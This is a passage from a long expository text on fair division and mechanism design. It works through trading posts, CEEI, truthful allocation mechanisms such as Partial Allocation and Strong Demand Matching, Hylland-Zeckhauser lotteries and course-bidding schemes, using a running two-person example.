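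We can learn little about strategic bidding from the weak guarantee for large groups. The worst case is much like the earlier example of the ten specialists, and honest buyers in an equal-budget market would lose just as much of the total.

*Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents* (Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta, 2016) therefore compares the trading post with CEEI, using the geometric mean of everyone's values, which is the nth root of the product that CEEI maximizes. Every equilibrium of the trading post achieves at least half of the maximum mean if each extra amount of the goods adds no more value than the last and at least two people want each good. This also holds for unequal budgets if the mean is weighted by budget. In the paper's worst example with additive values, the maximum is about 1.445 times what the equilibrium achieves. For Ann and Ben, it is 1.19 times.

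The proof compares a participant's equilibrium outcome with what she could get by withdrawing her bids and bidding instead for a scaled-down copy of her fair bundle. In equilibrium, she does at least as well as she would with those alternative bids. Adding up the cost of these bids shows that, with equal budgets, the ratio of fair value to equilibrium value averages at most 2 across participants. The ratio is 1.42 for Ann and 0.995 for Ben.

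If participants report additive values to a CEEI market and lie strategically, the same factor of 2 applies. But when participants need goods in fixed ratios, that market can lose a factor as large as the number of participants, while the trading post comes as close to the optimum as the designer likes if she sets a small enough minimum bid. Brânzei and colleagues suggest that the two differ because a bidder at the trading post can change the prices only of goods she spends tokens on, whereas a false report to the CEEI market can change how everyone else's tokens are spent.

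The condition that at least two people want each good is necessary. Suppose Ann wants only good 1 and Ben values both goods equally. Ben can win good 2 with any positive bid, and the smaller his bid, the more tokens he has left for good 1. But if he bids nothing, he loses good 2, so he has no best bid. The designer can avoid this problem by giving away any good that only one person wants.

Feldman and colleagues simulated the game with 100 machines and up to 250 users with additive values. When users took turns choosing their best bids, the bids settled within about five rounds. The total value was about 90% of the maximum, and there was almost no envy. With independent random values, this total was about 50% higher than when users simply bid in proportion to their values.

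These results assume that everyone bids well. If Ann naively puts all her tokens on good 1, Ben can win good 2 with a tiny bid and put the rest of his tokens on good 1. He gets 80 points and she gets 40, which is less than an equal split would give her. In a CEEI market, she could have reported her true values and been sure of 50. The trading post therefore suits teams with bidding software better than it suits people who bid once a year.

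### Signs of manipulation in the bids

A designer can use the reported values to estimate how much each participant could gain by lying. She treats the reports as honest, changes one person's report at a time and recalculates the market to see how much better that person could have done. If Ann and Ben report honestly, this check shows that Ben could gain almost 15 points and Ann only about 3. With three participants like Ann and three like Ben, it shows no gain large enough to worry about.

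The designer can also compare reports with what people do afterwards. If Ben claims to value good 1 three times as much as good 2 but leaves his share of good 1 idle, his report was probably false. Reports that follow the previous round's prices are also suspicious, because someone's true values for processor time should not depend on what it cost last week. But a team's needs may change along with everyone else's, for example before a shared deadline, so the designer should look for changes that have no such explanation.

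Watching prices is normal in a trading post, since even a participant who takes prices as given has to respond to them. A very small bid that wins nearly all of a good is a stronger sign of strategic bidding. If the bidder raises it sharply as soon as a rival appears, although her needs have not changed, she was probably relying on the lack of competition. The best bids in the formula follow this pattern, because a bidder needs few tokens to win most of a good that others ignore.

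Finally, identical reports can be a sign of lying. Polak cites a result that identical reports are an equilibrium exactly when everyone can get the bundle she truly likes best at the resulting prices. For example, Ann and Ben could both report 60 and 40. The prices would be 120 and 80, and the designer could give Ann five-sixths of good 1 and Ben everything else. Neither could then gain by changing their report. People with the same tastes would also submit identical reports, but they would not care which of the two bundles they got, since both cost 100 tokens. The designer can therefore let Ann and Ben choose. If Ann insists on one bundle and Ben on the other, at least one of the reports was false.

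## Making truth-telling the best choice

Ben could gain by lying in the equal-budget market because his report changed the prices he paid. For any given report from Ann, the bundles Ben could get by varying his own report form his menu. As Guo and Conitzer point out, a truthful mechanism must always give him his favourite bundle on this menu. Ann's report may affect Ben's menu, but only if she cannot gain by lying. The designer must also ensure that their two bundles together never require more of a good than there is.

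### Rising prices for a random first shopper

Guo and Conitzer avoid both difficulties by letting only one person choose, from a menu that no report can change. Their *increasing-price mechanism* is for two people with additive values:

1. Ann and Ben report their values, and a coin toss decides who shops first.
2. The first shopper gets one unit of currency. The designer uses it to buy her the best bundle according to her report. The price of each good rises as she spends more on it.
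3. The other person gets everything that is left.

In the linear version, a shopper who has already spent x units on a good pays for the next small piece of it at a rate of

f(x) = ax + b, where b = a/(eᵃ − 1),

per whole good. The designer chooses a, which determines how steeply prices rise. The formula for b ensures that someone who spends her whole budget on one good gets exactly all of it. If a is 2, b is about 0.313, and the price of a good rises from 0.31 to 2.31.

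The best way to shop is to keep buying whichever good currently offers the most value for its price. Ann starts with good 1 and buys only that until its price is four times that of good 2. From then on, she buys some of each and keeps the prices at that ratio. She ends up spending 89% of her currency on good 1 and 11% on good 2, which gets her 95% of good 1 and 26% of good 2. The results for a = 2 are:

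| | Ann's share of good 1 | Ann's share of good 2 | Ann's points | Ben's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann shops first | 95% | 26% | 81.3 | 46.4 |
| Ben shops first | 39% | 19% | 35.4 | 72.7 |
| Average | 67% | 23% | 58.4 | 59.5 |

With divisible goods, the designer can skip the coin toss and hand out the average shares directly. If both people would buy some of every good, Ann's average share of a good that she values at v and Ben values at w is

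½ + ln(v/w)/(2a).

For good 1, which she values twice as much as he does, this is ½ + ln(2)/4, or 67%. Guo and Conitzer prove that when such people share three or more goods, linear prices are the only increasing prices under which whoever values a good more always gets more of it.

The mechanism is truthful because an agent's report matters only when she shops first. She then faces prices the designer set in advance, so a false report can only make the designer buy her a worse bundle.

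Neither person can average less than 50 points. Suppose Ben would choose a bundle worth w points to Ann. When he shops first, she gets the remaining 100 − w points. When she shops first, she could choose that same bundle, so she gets at least w. Her average is therefore at least 50.

Rising prices stop the first shopper from taking all of a good they only slightly prefer. Suppose Ann wants only good 1, while Ben values the goods at 51 and 49 points. If each good had a fixed price of one unit, Ben would buy all of good 1 whenever he shopped first, and Ann would get nothing she wants. With rising prices, he buys 73% of good 1 and 71% of good 2, which leaves Ann with 27 points. Their combined value, averaged over who shops first, rises from 100 points to 124, out of a possible 149.

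That example is close to the worst case for two goods. Guo and Conitzer show that with a = 2, the mechanism always achieves at least 82.8% of the largest possible total. They also used a computer to search for the best truthful mechanism when values are multiples of 2 points, and found that none could guarantee more than 84.1%.

This ceiling applies only to mechanisms that hand out everything. In *Better Strategyproof Mechanisms without Payments or Prior*, Cheung (2016) repeated the search with a finer grid of values and lowered the ceiling to almost exactly 5/6, or 83.3%. He also found a mechanism that reaches 5/6, which would give Ann 58.2 points and Ben 65.1. If the designer may throw away some of the goods, the ceiling is 86.4%, and Cheung's mechanism for this case guarantees slightly more than 5/6.

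### Why many goods are harder

The guarantee for increasing prices gets weaker as the number of goods grows. Suppose there are 1,000 goods and Ann wants only good 1. Ben values good 1 eight times as much as each of the others, so it is worth only 0.8 of his 100 points. His single unit of currency can buy either good 1 or about three of the others, so if he shops first, he spends it all on good 1 and Ann gets 999 goods she does not want. If Ann shops first, she gets 100 points and Ben gets 99.2. Averaged over the two orders, the total is 100 points out of a possible 199.2, barely more than an equal split guarantees.

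Guo and Conitzer prove that the guarantee of any increasing-price mechanism falls to 50% as the number of goods grows. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, in *Positive Results for Mechanism Design without Money*, cite a 2011 proof that the same limit applies to every *swap-dictatorial* mechanism. In such a mechanism, a randomly chosen person picks her favourite bundle from a fixed menu and the other person gets the rest.

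*When is Truthfully Allocating Chores no Harder than Goods?* (2025) restates a 2023 theorem that every truthful mechanism for two people is swap-dictatorial if it treats them alike, hands out everything and responds smoothly to their reports. To guarantee more than half of the largest total with many goods, a designer has to give up one of these properties, and the best-known alternative does so by throwing goods away.

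### Keeping only part of a fair bundle

The *Partial Allocation mechanism* of Cole and colleagues works for any number of people. It starts from the proportionally fair allocation, which is also the outcome of the equal-budget market:

1. Compute the proportionally fair allocation from everyone's reports.
2. For each participant i, compute what the proportionally fair allocation would be if she were absent.
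3. Let her keep a fraction fᵢ of every good in her fair bundle, and throw the rest away.

With equal budgets, the fraction is

fᵢ = (product of the others' values in the fair allocation) / (product of the others' values if i were absent).

In the fair allocation, Ann gets good 1, worth 80 points to her, and Ben gets good 2, worth 60 to him. If Ann were absent, Ben would get everything, worth 100 points. Because her presence reduces his value to 60% of that, she keeps 60% of good 1, worth 48 points to her. Ben's presence reduces Ann's value to 80% of what it would be without him, so he keeps 80% of good 2, also worth 48 points to him.

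To see why nobody gains by lying, write out what Ann finally receives:

(her true value for her fair bundle × product of the others' reported values) / (product of the others' values if she were absent).

Her report does not affect the denominator. If she reports honestly, the numerator is the product that the designer maximizes when computing the fair allocation. If she lies, the designer maximizes a different product, and the resulting allocation cannot make the true product any larger. This holds whether or not the other participants are honest.

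Ben's old lie of 75 and 25 now leaves him with 39 points instead of 48. His market bundle is still worth 73.3 points to him, but he keeps only 53.3% of it because Ann's value falls to 53.3 points.

### How much each person keeps

Cole and colleagues prove that with n participants and equal budgets, everyone keeps at least

(1 + 1/(n − 1))^−(n − 1)

of her fair bundle. This is 50% for two people, 44% for three and 39% for ten. As the group grows, it approaches 1/e, or 36.8%.

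The proof relies on the fact that in any move away from the fair allocation, the percentage changes in people's values add up to zero or less. Ann gets nothing in the allocation that the others would have without her, so her change is −100% and the others' gains add up to at most 100%. For a given sum of gains, the product of the others' values grows most if they all gain the same percentage, which is at most 100%/(n − 1). The product can therefore grow by a factor of at most (1 + 1/(n − 1))^(n − 1), so Ann's fraction is at least one divided by this factor.

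The worst case is a single good. If ten people share it, the fair allocation gives each a tenth, but each keeps only 39% of that tenth, and the designer throws away the remaining 61% of the good.

If budgets are unequal, the bound depends on them. In a two-person market, someone with two-thirds of the tokens keeps at least 58% of her fair bundle, and the other person keeps at least 44% of his.

In a larger market, Partial Allocation can waste more even as lying becomes less of a problem. Suppose there are three people with Ann's values, three with Ben's, and three units of each good. In the equal-budget market, each Ann gets 80 points and each Ben gets 60, and nobody can gain by lying. But under Partial Allocation, removing one Ann would let the other two have one and a half units each instead of one. The product of their values would rise by a factor of 1.5², so each Ann keeps only 44% of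 her unit, worth 36 points. Each Ben gets 27 points, whereas an equal split would give all six people 50.

Partial Allocation works best when people want different things. If Ann values two goods at 90 and 10 points and Ben values them at 10 and 90, each keeps 90% of their preferred good, worth 81 points to them. If 100 people each want only one good, and no two want the same one, nobody imposes a loss on anyone else, so each keeps all of their good.

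The mechanism works only if the designer knows how much value a person loses when part of their bundle is removed. With additive values or fixed-ratio needs, 60% of a bundle provides 60% of its value. If value instead grows with the square root of the amount received, the designer can leave the person 36% of the bundle to preserve 60% of its value. The method fails for a team that needs the entire cluster, because removing any part of its bundle would make the rest useless.

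Cole and colleagues also prove that nobody envies anyone else's share, for both additive values and fixed-ratio needs. For instance, Ann's 60% of good 1 is worth 48 points to her, while Ben's 80% of good 2 would be worth only 16 to her.

The mechanism also tolerates small errors in computing the allocations. If the computed product of values is always within 1% of the maximum, a lie can increase a person's value by at most about 2%.

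The same calculation limits the gains from lying if the designer throws nothing away. Telling the truth maximizes the value of the full bundle times the fraction kept, which is always between 1/e and 1. A lie can therefore increase the value of the full bundle by a factor of at most e (about 2.72), or at most 2 when there are two people. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (2026) proves the same 1/e bound for voters who divide a budget by maximizing the product of their utilities.

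Partial Allocation guarantees 50% for two people and 36.8% for large groups, while the upper bounds for truthful mechanisms are 75% and about 50%. Cole and colleagues posed closing this gap as an open problem, and it still appears to be open in late 2026.

*On the Limitations of Truthful Maximin Share Approximation* (2026) studies similar limits for goods that cannot be divided. It measures fairness by a person's *maximin share*, which is the most she could guarantee herself if she sorted the goods into bundles, one per person, and received the worst one. In large groups, no truthful mechanism can ensure that everyone always gets more than 90% of her maximin share, even if it uses lotteries, although 95% is possible when everyone is honest.

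### Beating half of the largest total

An equal split wastes the most when two people want different goods, while Partial Allocation wastes the most when they want the same ones. If Ann and Ben had identical values, a fair bundle would be worth 50 points to each of them, but under Partial Allocation each would keep only half of it, worth 25 points.

Cole and colleagues first combined Partial Allocation with a swap-dictatorial rule. Their mechanism cuts every good in half and puts one set of halves through Partial Allocation. Each person in turn is then the dictator for half of the other set and takes her favourite goods, up to half of the total number. Ann and Ben get 64 and 54 points. In general, the combination achieves at least two-thirds of the total in the fair allocation, which itself achieves at least 93.3% of the largest possible total. The combination therefore guarantees 62.2% of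 the largest possible total.

Their *Max mechanism* is simpler and has a better guarantee. The designer computes the results of Partial Allocation and an equal split, then uses whichever has the larger total. For Ann and Ben, Partial Allocation yields 96 points and an equal split yields 100, so each person gets half of each good.

Choosing between two truthful mechanisms often creates a new reason to lie, but it doesn't here. With two people, Partial Allocation gives both the same number of points, which is the product of their fair values divided by 100. If they report honestly, the option with the larger total is therefore better for both. A lie could change which option the designer uses or reduce what the liar gets from Partial Allocation, but neither would help the liar.

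Cole and colleagues prove that the Max mechanism achieves at least two-thirds of the largest possible total, S, for any number of goods. If S is at most 150 points, the 100 points from an equal split are enough. If S is more than 150, Partial Allocation yields at least 2S − 200 points, which is also at least two-thirds of S.

Cheung raised the guarantee slightly, to 67.8%, by averaging the Max mechanism with two versions of Partial Allocation that give one person a larger budget than the other. The better worst case does not help Ann and Ben, who would get only about 47 and 48 points.

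### Dividing goods like bets

Partial Allocation can leave people with less than they would get from an equal split. Increasing prices avoid this, but only for two people. *An Equivalence Between Fair Division and Wagering Mechanisms* adapts a betting mechanism for larger groups. The resulting mechanism is truthful and envy-free, and it gives everyone at least as much as an equal split would.

Suppose several forecasters each put the same stake into a pool and report the probability they assign to each outcome of an event. Once the outcome is known, the organizer divides the pool, giving more to those who made better forecasts. We can divide goods the same way by treating each good as an outcome and each person's scaled values as probabilities. Ann's values of 80 and 20 become a forecast of 80% and 20%, and her share of good 1 is the share of the pool she would win if outcome 1 occurred.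 Her total value for the goods she gets then equals her expected winnings.

A *proper scoring rule* is a formula that gives forecasters the highest expected score for reporting their true beliefs. One such rule scores a forecast r on good j as

s(r, j) = 1 − ½[(1 − rⱼ)² + sum of rₖ² over the other goods k].

Each of n participants then gets this share of good j:

(1/n) × (1 + her score on j − the others' average score on j).

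Ann scores 0.96 on good 1 and 0.36 on good 2, while Ben scores 0.64 and 0.84. Ann therefore gets ½ × (1 + 0.96 − 0.64) = 66% of good 1 and, by the same formula, 26% of good 2. Ben gets the rest. Each person's share is worth 58 points to them.

Ann cannot affect Ben's scores, so she does best by reporting honestly, which maximizes her own expected score. By her own values, her score is then at least as high as anyone else's, so she gets at least 1/n of her total value and does not prefer another person's bundle.

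In a large group, however, these shares cannot differ much from an equal split. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so nobody can get more than 2/n of any good. If 100 people each want a different good, each gets at most 2 points, whereas Partial Allocation would give each of them 100.

### Spending everything on one good

The *Strong Demand Matching mechanism*, which Cole and colleagues designed with Czech voucher privatisation in mind, suits the opposite case, where many people compete for each good. It gives every participant one unit of scrip and searches for prices at which each can spend it all on a single good. The mechanism requires additive values and equal budgets.

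1. Every good starts at a price of 1.
2. Each participant looks for the good with the highest value per unit of scrip. A good has room for as many people as its price, rounded down. At a price of 3.4, for example, it has room for three.
3. The designer matches as many people as possible to their best goods. If someone is left over, she raises the prices of the over-demanded goods by the same percentage. She stops when one of those prices reaches a whole number, which makes room for another person, or when someone finds a different good equally attractive. She then tries the matching again.
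4. When everyone has a match, each person gets a fraction 1/p of her good, where p is its price. The designer throws away anything left over.

Ann and Ben want different goods at the starting prices, so they match immediately. Ann gets all of good 1 and Ben gets all of good 2, for 80 and 60 points respectively. This is the equal-budget market allocation, and nothing is wasted.

If Ben reports 75 and 25 instead, he and Ann both seem to want good 1. Its price rises to 2, at which there is enough for both, and each gets half. Ben ends up with 20 points instead of 60, and the designer throws away all of good 2.

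The proof of truthfulness relies on the procedure always stopping at the lowest prices, from 1 upwards, that let it match everyone. Suppose Ann could lie and get good j at a price of q. Now suppose the procedure continues from the prices her lie produced, but with her true values. Everyone else is already matched, and Ann's place on good j is free. The prices of any goods she prefers may rise, but before the price of j could rise, the free place would make it possible to match everyone, perhaps by moving some of the others to goods they like equally well. The procedure therefore stops with j still at q and Ann on her best good, which gives her at least as much as the lie. If she had been honest from the beginning, every price would have been at least as low, so lying cannot help her.

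The guarantee depends on the equal-budget equilibrium prices, measured in units of one person's budget. If pⱼ is the equilibrium price of good j and ⌈pⱼ⌉ is that price rounded up to a whole number, everyone gets at least

minⱼ pⱼ/⌈pⱼ⌉

of her proportionally fair value. If all prices are at least 10, this is at least 10/11, or 91%. With three people like Ann, three like Ben and three units of each good, both prices are exactly 3, so everyone gets her full fair value.

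The proof starts with an equilibrium allocation and draws a line between each person and every good she gets part of. If these lines form a loop, people can trade around it until one line disappears, and nobody loses because everyone is buying goods that are equally good value for her. Once all the loops are gone, the designer can assign each person to one of her goods so that no more than ⌈pⱼ⌉ people share good j. Raising all prices by the factor f that is just large enough to make room for them doesn't change anyone's favourite goods, because relative prices stay the same. Strong Demand Matching finds the lowest prices that work, so its prices are no higher than these, and nobody loses more than a factor of f.

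Rounding loses a lot of value when prices are low. Suppose Ann and Ben divide ten goods and value each at 10 points. The equilibrium price of a good is 0.2, but Strong Demand Matching starts every price at 1 and matches each person to a single good. They get 10 points each instead of 50, and eight goods go unassigned.

With only two goods, a related mechanism by Cole and colleagues guarantees each of n participants at least n/(n + 1) of their fair value. In the equilibrium allocation, at most one person needs to receive parts of both goods. The designer gives this person either an equal share of good 1 with the people who get only good 1 or an equal share of good 2 with the people who get only good 2, whichever is better for her. The designer then shrinks the others' bundles until everyone has the same percentage of their own fair value, which is at least 90% with nine people.

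### Discarded goods as payments

Throwing goods away may seem unrelated to charging money, but Partial Allocation is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism in disguise. Replace each participant's value vᵢ with its logarithm, uᵢ = log vᵢ. The proportionally fair allocation maximizes the product of the values, so it also maximizes the sum of these logarithms, just as VCG maximizes the sum of values. VCG then charges each participant the loss that her presence causes the others. In logarithms, this is

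(sum of the others' uₖ if i were absent) − (sum of the others' uₖ in the fair allocation).

Subtracting a payment from log vᵢ is the same as multiplying vᵢ by a fraction, and Cole and colleagues show that this fraction is fᵢ. Ann lowers Ben's value from 100 points to 60, so her payment is log 100 − log 60, or about 0.51. Subtracting this payment from log 80 gives log 48, which is the logarithm of the value she would get from keeping 60% of good 1.

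This also explains why the mechanism works even though people's points have no common unit. Under VCG with dollar payments, larger numbers would count as greater need, but here rescaling Ann's values only adds a constant to her logarithm, so the fractions don't change.

Strong Demand Matching also has a counterpart with money. A participant who maximizes value per unit of scrip, v/p, also maximizes log v − log p, so she behaves like a buyer with real money whose value is log v and who faces a price of log p. Raising prices by a fixed percentage adds a fixed amount to their logarithms, as in an ordinary ascending auction where each buyer wants one item.

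As with money, the participant must lose the payment, but the goods do not have to go to waste. A manager could give the leftover computing time to people outside the scheme, but she could not return it to Ann and Ben in proportion to what they had lost, because that would cancel the payments and bring back the incentive to lie.

### Which mechanism to use

With the original values, Ann and Ben get the following results from truthful mechanisms:

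| Mechanism | Ann | Ben | Guarantee | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50 | 50 | 1/n of each person's total value | People have similar tastes, or the designer can't collect reports |
| Increasing prices (a = 2) | 58 | 60 | 82.8% of the largest total with two goods | Two people divide two goods or a few |
| Scoring rule | 58 | 58 | 1/n of each person's total value, and no envy | Everyone must do at least as well as with an equal split, and the group is small |
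| Partial Allocation | 48 | 48 | 50% of fair value for two people, at least 36.8% for any number | People want mostly different goods, or need goods in fixed ratios |
| Max | 50 | 50 | Two-thirds of the largest total for two people | Two people divide many goods |
| Strong Demand Matching | 80 | 60 | min p/⌈p⌉ of fair value | There are many more people than goods, and every good is in demand |

Strong Demand Matching does best here only because both equilibrium prices happen to equal one budget. If Ben valued the goods at 60 and 40, the price of good 1 would rise to 1.5 before he switched to good 2. Ann would get two-thirds of good 1, worth 53 points to her, and Ben would get good 2, worth 40 to him. With increasing prices, Ann would get about 52 points and Ben about 53.

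A designer with many participants may not need any of these mechanisms. If nobody can buy more than a small share of any good, participants gain little by lying in the ordinary equal-budget market, which also discards nothing useful.

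## Allocating goods that cannot be divided

So far, Ann and Ben could buy any fraction of a good. Suppose instead that they both want the last seat in a class, and each has 100 tokens. Both want to buy the seat at any price up to 100 tokens, but neither can buy it at a higher price. No price matches demand to the single seat, so there is no competitive equilibrium.

Babaioff and colleagues point out that this failure depends on the budgets being exactly equal. If Ann had 101 tokens and Ben had 100, a price of 101 would clear the market. But Ann would then get the seat because of one extra token, which is hardly fairer than tossing a coin. A designer can do better by selling chances of getting a seat, or by allocating several goods to each person so that the whole outcome doesn't depend on one token.

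### Selling probabilities

Hylland and Zeckhauser proposed selling chances in 1979. In their scheme, n people must each get exactly one of n positions, such as dormitory rooms or jobs. Everyone has the same budget B and spends it on probabilities. If person i values position j at vᵢⱼ and its price is pⱼ, she chooses probabilities xᵢⱼ to maximize

Σⱼ vᵢⱼxᵢⱼ, subject to Σⱼ pⱼxᵢⱼ ≤ B and Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = 1.

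The last condition is new. Her chances must add up to 100% because she must end up with exactly one position. The prices are in equilibrium if, for each position, the chances people buy also add up to 100%.

Take the earlier example of three students who rank three seats in the same order. Ann values the seats at 100, 80 and 0 points, while Ben and Cara each value them at 100, 20 and 0. Choosing in a random order is worth 60 points to Ann and 40 each to Ben and Cara. With 100 tokens each, they can all do better:

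| | Seat 1 | Seat 2 | Seat 3 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 200 | 100 | 0 | |
| Ann | 0% | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| Ben | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50 |
| Cara | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50 |

Ann gets 0.8 points per token from seat 2 and 0.5 from seat 1, so she buys all of seat 2. Ben and Cara each get 0.5 points per token from seat 1 and 0.2 from seat 2, so each buys half of seat 1 and takes the free seat 3 the rest of the time.

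The designer can carry this out by giving Ann seat 2 and tossing a coin between Ben and Cara. The chances are harder to coordinate with more people, but by the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, some lottery over complete assignments produces exactly those chances whenever every row and column of such a table adds up to 100%.

Nobody envies anyone else's chances, because everyone could have bought the same ones. But once the coin is tossed, either Ben or Cara gets the worst seat and envies the other two people.

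### Why a satisfied buyer must choose the cheapest lottery

A student who is certain to get her favourite seat has nothing else to buy, so she may have tokens left over. This can make an equilibrium wasteful.

Suppose there are two students and two seats. Ann likes both seats equally, and Ben wants only seat 1. If seat 1 costs 200 tokens and seat 2 is free, Ann may buy a 50% chance of each. Ben spends his tokens on the remaining 50% chance of seat 1 and takes seat 2 otherwise. Both have the best lottery they can afford and all the chances are sold, but Ben has only a 50% chance of the seat he wants. Ann would have been just as happy taking seat 2 and leaving seat 1 to him.

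Hylland and Zeckhauser therefore require anyone with several equally good lotteries to take the cheapest. Ann then takes the free seat, the price of seat 1 falls to 100 tokens, and Ben gets seat 1 for certain. The same rule restored efficiency in the earlier example of a buyer who had no use for more than 20% of a good.

### Finding the prices of lotteries

An equilibrium always exists, but there may be several. In the example with three students, prices of 250, 50 and 0 tokens also clear the market. Ann buys a 25% chance of seat 1 and a 75% chance of seat 2, worth 85 points, while Ben and Cara get 40 points each, no more than if the students chose in a random order. Halfway between the two sets of prices, at 225, 75 and 0, the students together would want 106% of seat 1 and only 83% of seat 2, so the market would not clear.

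Separate equilibria like these rule out a method like the Eisenberg-Gale program, because the solutions of a convex program form a connected set. *Computational Complexity of the Hylland-Zeckhauser Scheme for One-Sided Matching Markets* (Vazirani and Yannakakis, 2020) makes this argument with a different example, in which every equilibrium also involves irrational numbers. But it gives a fast algorithm for the case where each person divides the positions into two levels, such as acceptable and unacceptable.

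*Settling the Complexity of Hylland–Zeckhauser Equilibria* (Liu, Tao and Yan, 2026) proves that finding an exact equilibrium is FIXP-complete in general, which makes it as hard as finding an exact Nash equilibrium of a three-player game. *Computational Hardness of the Hylland-Zeckhauser Scheme* (2021) shows that even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard to find if the permitted error is small enough.

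The algorithm by Liu and colleagues allows larger errors and runs in polynomial time. It fills every position exactly. Suppose everyone has 100 tokens and values her worst position at 0 points and her best at 100. Then nobody overspends by more than about 7.6 tokens, and nobody could gain more than about 7.6 points by switching to another lottery that costs at most 100 tokens. Their earlier algorithm allowed errors of 36.8.

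### Bidding points for courses

Students usually need several classes, and many business schools have let them bid for seats with points. *Course Bidding at Business Schools* (Sönmez and Ünver, 2010) describes the University of Michigan's procedure, which Columbia, Yale and others used in similar forms. Each student divides a fixed number of points among the classes she wants. The registrar goes through all students' bids from highest to lowest. A bid succeeds if the class still has a seat and the student still has room in her schedule. As at Kellogg, the price of a full class is the lowest successful bid.

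The registrar uses bids both to decide who has the strongest claim to each seat and to guess which classes a student prefers, since her highest bids fill her schedule first. These two uses conflict. Columbia and Berkeley advised students to bid only "a token point or two" on a class that they did not expect to fill up, and this is good advice even when the class is a student's favourite.

Sönmez and Ünver give the example of a student who can take five of six classes. Her favourite is worth 150 to her and the others are worth 100 each. She has 1,001 points to bid. She is sure her favourite will have empty seats, and thinks a bid of 200 has a 70% chance of success in each of the others. Her best plan is to bid 1 on her favourite and 200 on each of the other five. All five large bids succeed with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Her schedule then fills before the registrar reaches her bid of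 1, so she misses her favourite class even though it has empty seats.

Their solution is to ask students for a ranking as well as bids. The registrar then uses a version of the *deferred acceptance* procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962:

1. Each student applies to the classes at the top of her ranking, up to the number she can take.
2. Each class provisionally keeps its highest bidders and rejects the rest.
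3. Rejected students apply to the next classes on their lists, and the classes choose again from everyone who has applied.
4. The procedure stops when no class rejects anyone.

The student in the example now applies to her favourite class first and keeps it. With the same bids, the average value of her schedule rises from about 475 to 483. If students cannot influence the prices, they cannot gain by submitting a false ranking.

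Krishna and Ünver (2005), in *A Field Experiment on Course Bidding at Business Schools*, compared students' bids with their stated preferences. In spring 2004, 535 Michigan students bid on 135 classes. A few hours after bidding closed, before anyone knew the results, Krishna and Ünver asked the students to rank the classes they had bid on. Of the 489 who replied, 375 gave a ranking that contradicted their bids.

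Krishna and Ünver then ran both procedures on the same bids. Deferred acceptance gave 101 of the 489 students a clearly better schedule and two a clearly worse one. It made no difference to 366, and the comparison was unclear for the other 20. The two who did worse had won seats with low bids under Michigan's procedure because some higher bidders already had schedules full of classes they wanted less.

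The comparison holds the bids fixed, although students might have bid differently if they had known they could also submit a ranking. It also leaves out the two-week add/drop period, which would have corrected some of the mistakes. Laboratory experiments in the later version, *Improving the Efficiency of Course Bidding at Business Schools*, also favoured deferred acceptance.

Budish (2008), in *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem*, argues that course bidding also treats points as if they were real money. Suppose Alice has 1,000 points, values four classes at 700, 200, 50 and 50, and bids those amounts. If the prices are 900, 250, 100 and 75, all her bids fail. If she were bidding dollars, she would be content to keep them, but she would rather have spent her points on the first and third classes. A ranking would not have helped, because she had to divide her points before she knew the prices.

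### Budgets that are nearly equal

Budish's alternative is to let a computer find the prices first and then spend each student's tokens for her. The published version of his paper, *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem* (2011), calls the result an *approximate CEEI*. The procedure is as follows:

1. Students report their preferences over whole schedules.
2. Each student gets a random budget between 1 and 1 + β, where β is a small number and no two budgets are the same.
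3. The computer looks for prices at which students' best affordable schedules come close to filling the classes, and gives them those schedules.

The small differences between budgets let a price separate students who want the same thing. Suppose 100 students want a seat in a class of 50 and nothing else. With equal budgets, either all of them can afford it or none can. If their budgets all differ, a price between the 50th and 51st highest budgets sells exactly 50 seats.

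This does not always work when students want combinations of classes, because a change in one price can make a student drop several classes and pick up others. Budish therefore allows some *clearing error*. Let zⱼ be the number of students assigned to class j minus its number of seats, and ignore empty seats in free classes. However small β is, as long as it is positive, there are prices for which

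√(Σⱼ zⱼ²) ≤ √(kM/2),

where k is the largest number of classes that a student can take and M is the number of classes on offer. At Harvard Business School, k was 5 and M was 50, so the limit is about 11. This permits an error of 11 seats in one class, or of three seats in each of 13 classes, out of about 4,500 seats in total. The limit does not depend on how many students or seats there are, so the error becomes relatively less important as a school grows.

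The result is also approximately fair. One student may envy another, but if their budgets are close enough, removing some single class from the other's schedule would end the envy. To prove this, suppose Ann envies Ben's schedule of five classes and would still envy it whichever class he lost. She can't afford any of the five schedules made by dropping one of his classes, or she would have bought one, so each costs more than her budget b. Each class appears in four of these schedules, so four times the price of Ben's full schedule is more than 5b, and the full schedule costs more than 5b/4. Ben can't afford that if his budget is at most 25% larger than Ann's.

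Budish's other guarantee uses the maximin share, the bundle a person could be sure of if she divided the goods and chose last. When β is small enough, every student gets a bundle at least as good as her maximin share would be with one more student. In his example, two people divide a big diamond, a small diamond, a pretty rock and an ugly rock, and each can take two items. The fairest division pairs the big diamond with the ugly rock and the small diamond with the pretty one. An approximate CEEI gives each person a diamond, but whoever gets the small one may also get the ugly rock.

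If one person chose both of her items before anyone else chose, she would take both diamonds. Such *dictatorships*, in which students choose whole schedules in turn, are the only mechanisms for this problem that are both efficient and strategy-proof. Budish avoids dictatorships by giving up a little of both properties. His mechanism is strategy-proof only in the large, and clearing errors can leave seats empty that students want.

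Neither fairness guarantee helps Ann and Ben when they both want a single seat. Giving it to Ann satisfies both guarantees even though Ben gets nothing, because his envy would end if we took the seat away from her, and his maximin share is zero.

The random budgets also make the mechanism a lottery. According to *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives* (2025), an approximate CEEI is neither *ordinally efficient* nor *ordinally envy-free*. This means that a different lottery could sometimes be better for every student, however strongly each one prefers her first choice, and that a student may prefer another's chances to her own.

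Budish tested the idea with data from Harvard's course draft, in which students took turns choosing one class at a time and often chose strategically. Using their true preferences from surveys, he found that an approximate CEEI gave a better distribution of outcomes than the actual draft. The approximate CEEI did slightly worse than the draft would have if everyone had chosen honestly.

### Exact equilibria with generic budgets

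With only a few people, a designer may be able to avoid clearing error entirely. Babaioff and colleagues study *generic* budgets, which may be far apart but include tiny random amounts to prevent exact coincidences. If two people have additive values and nearly equal generic budgets, there is always an equilibrium in which every item is sold.

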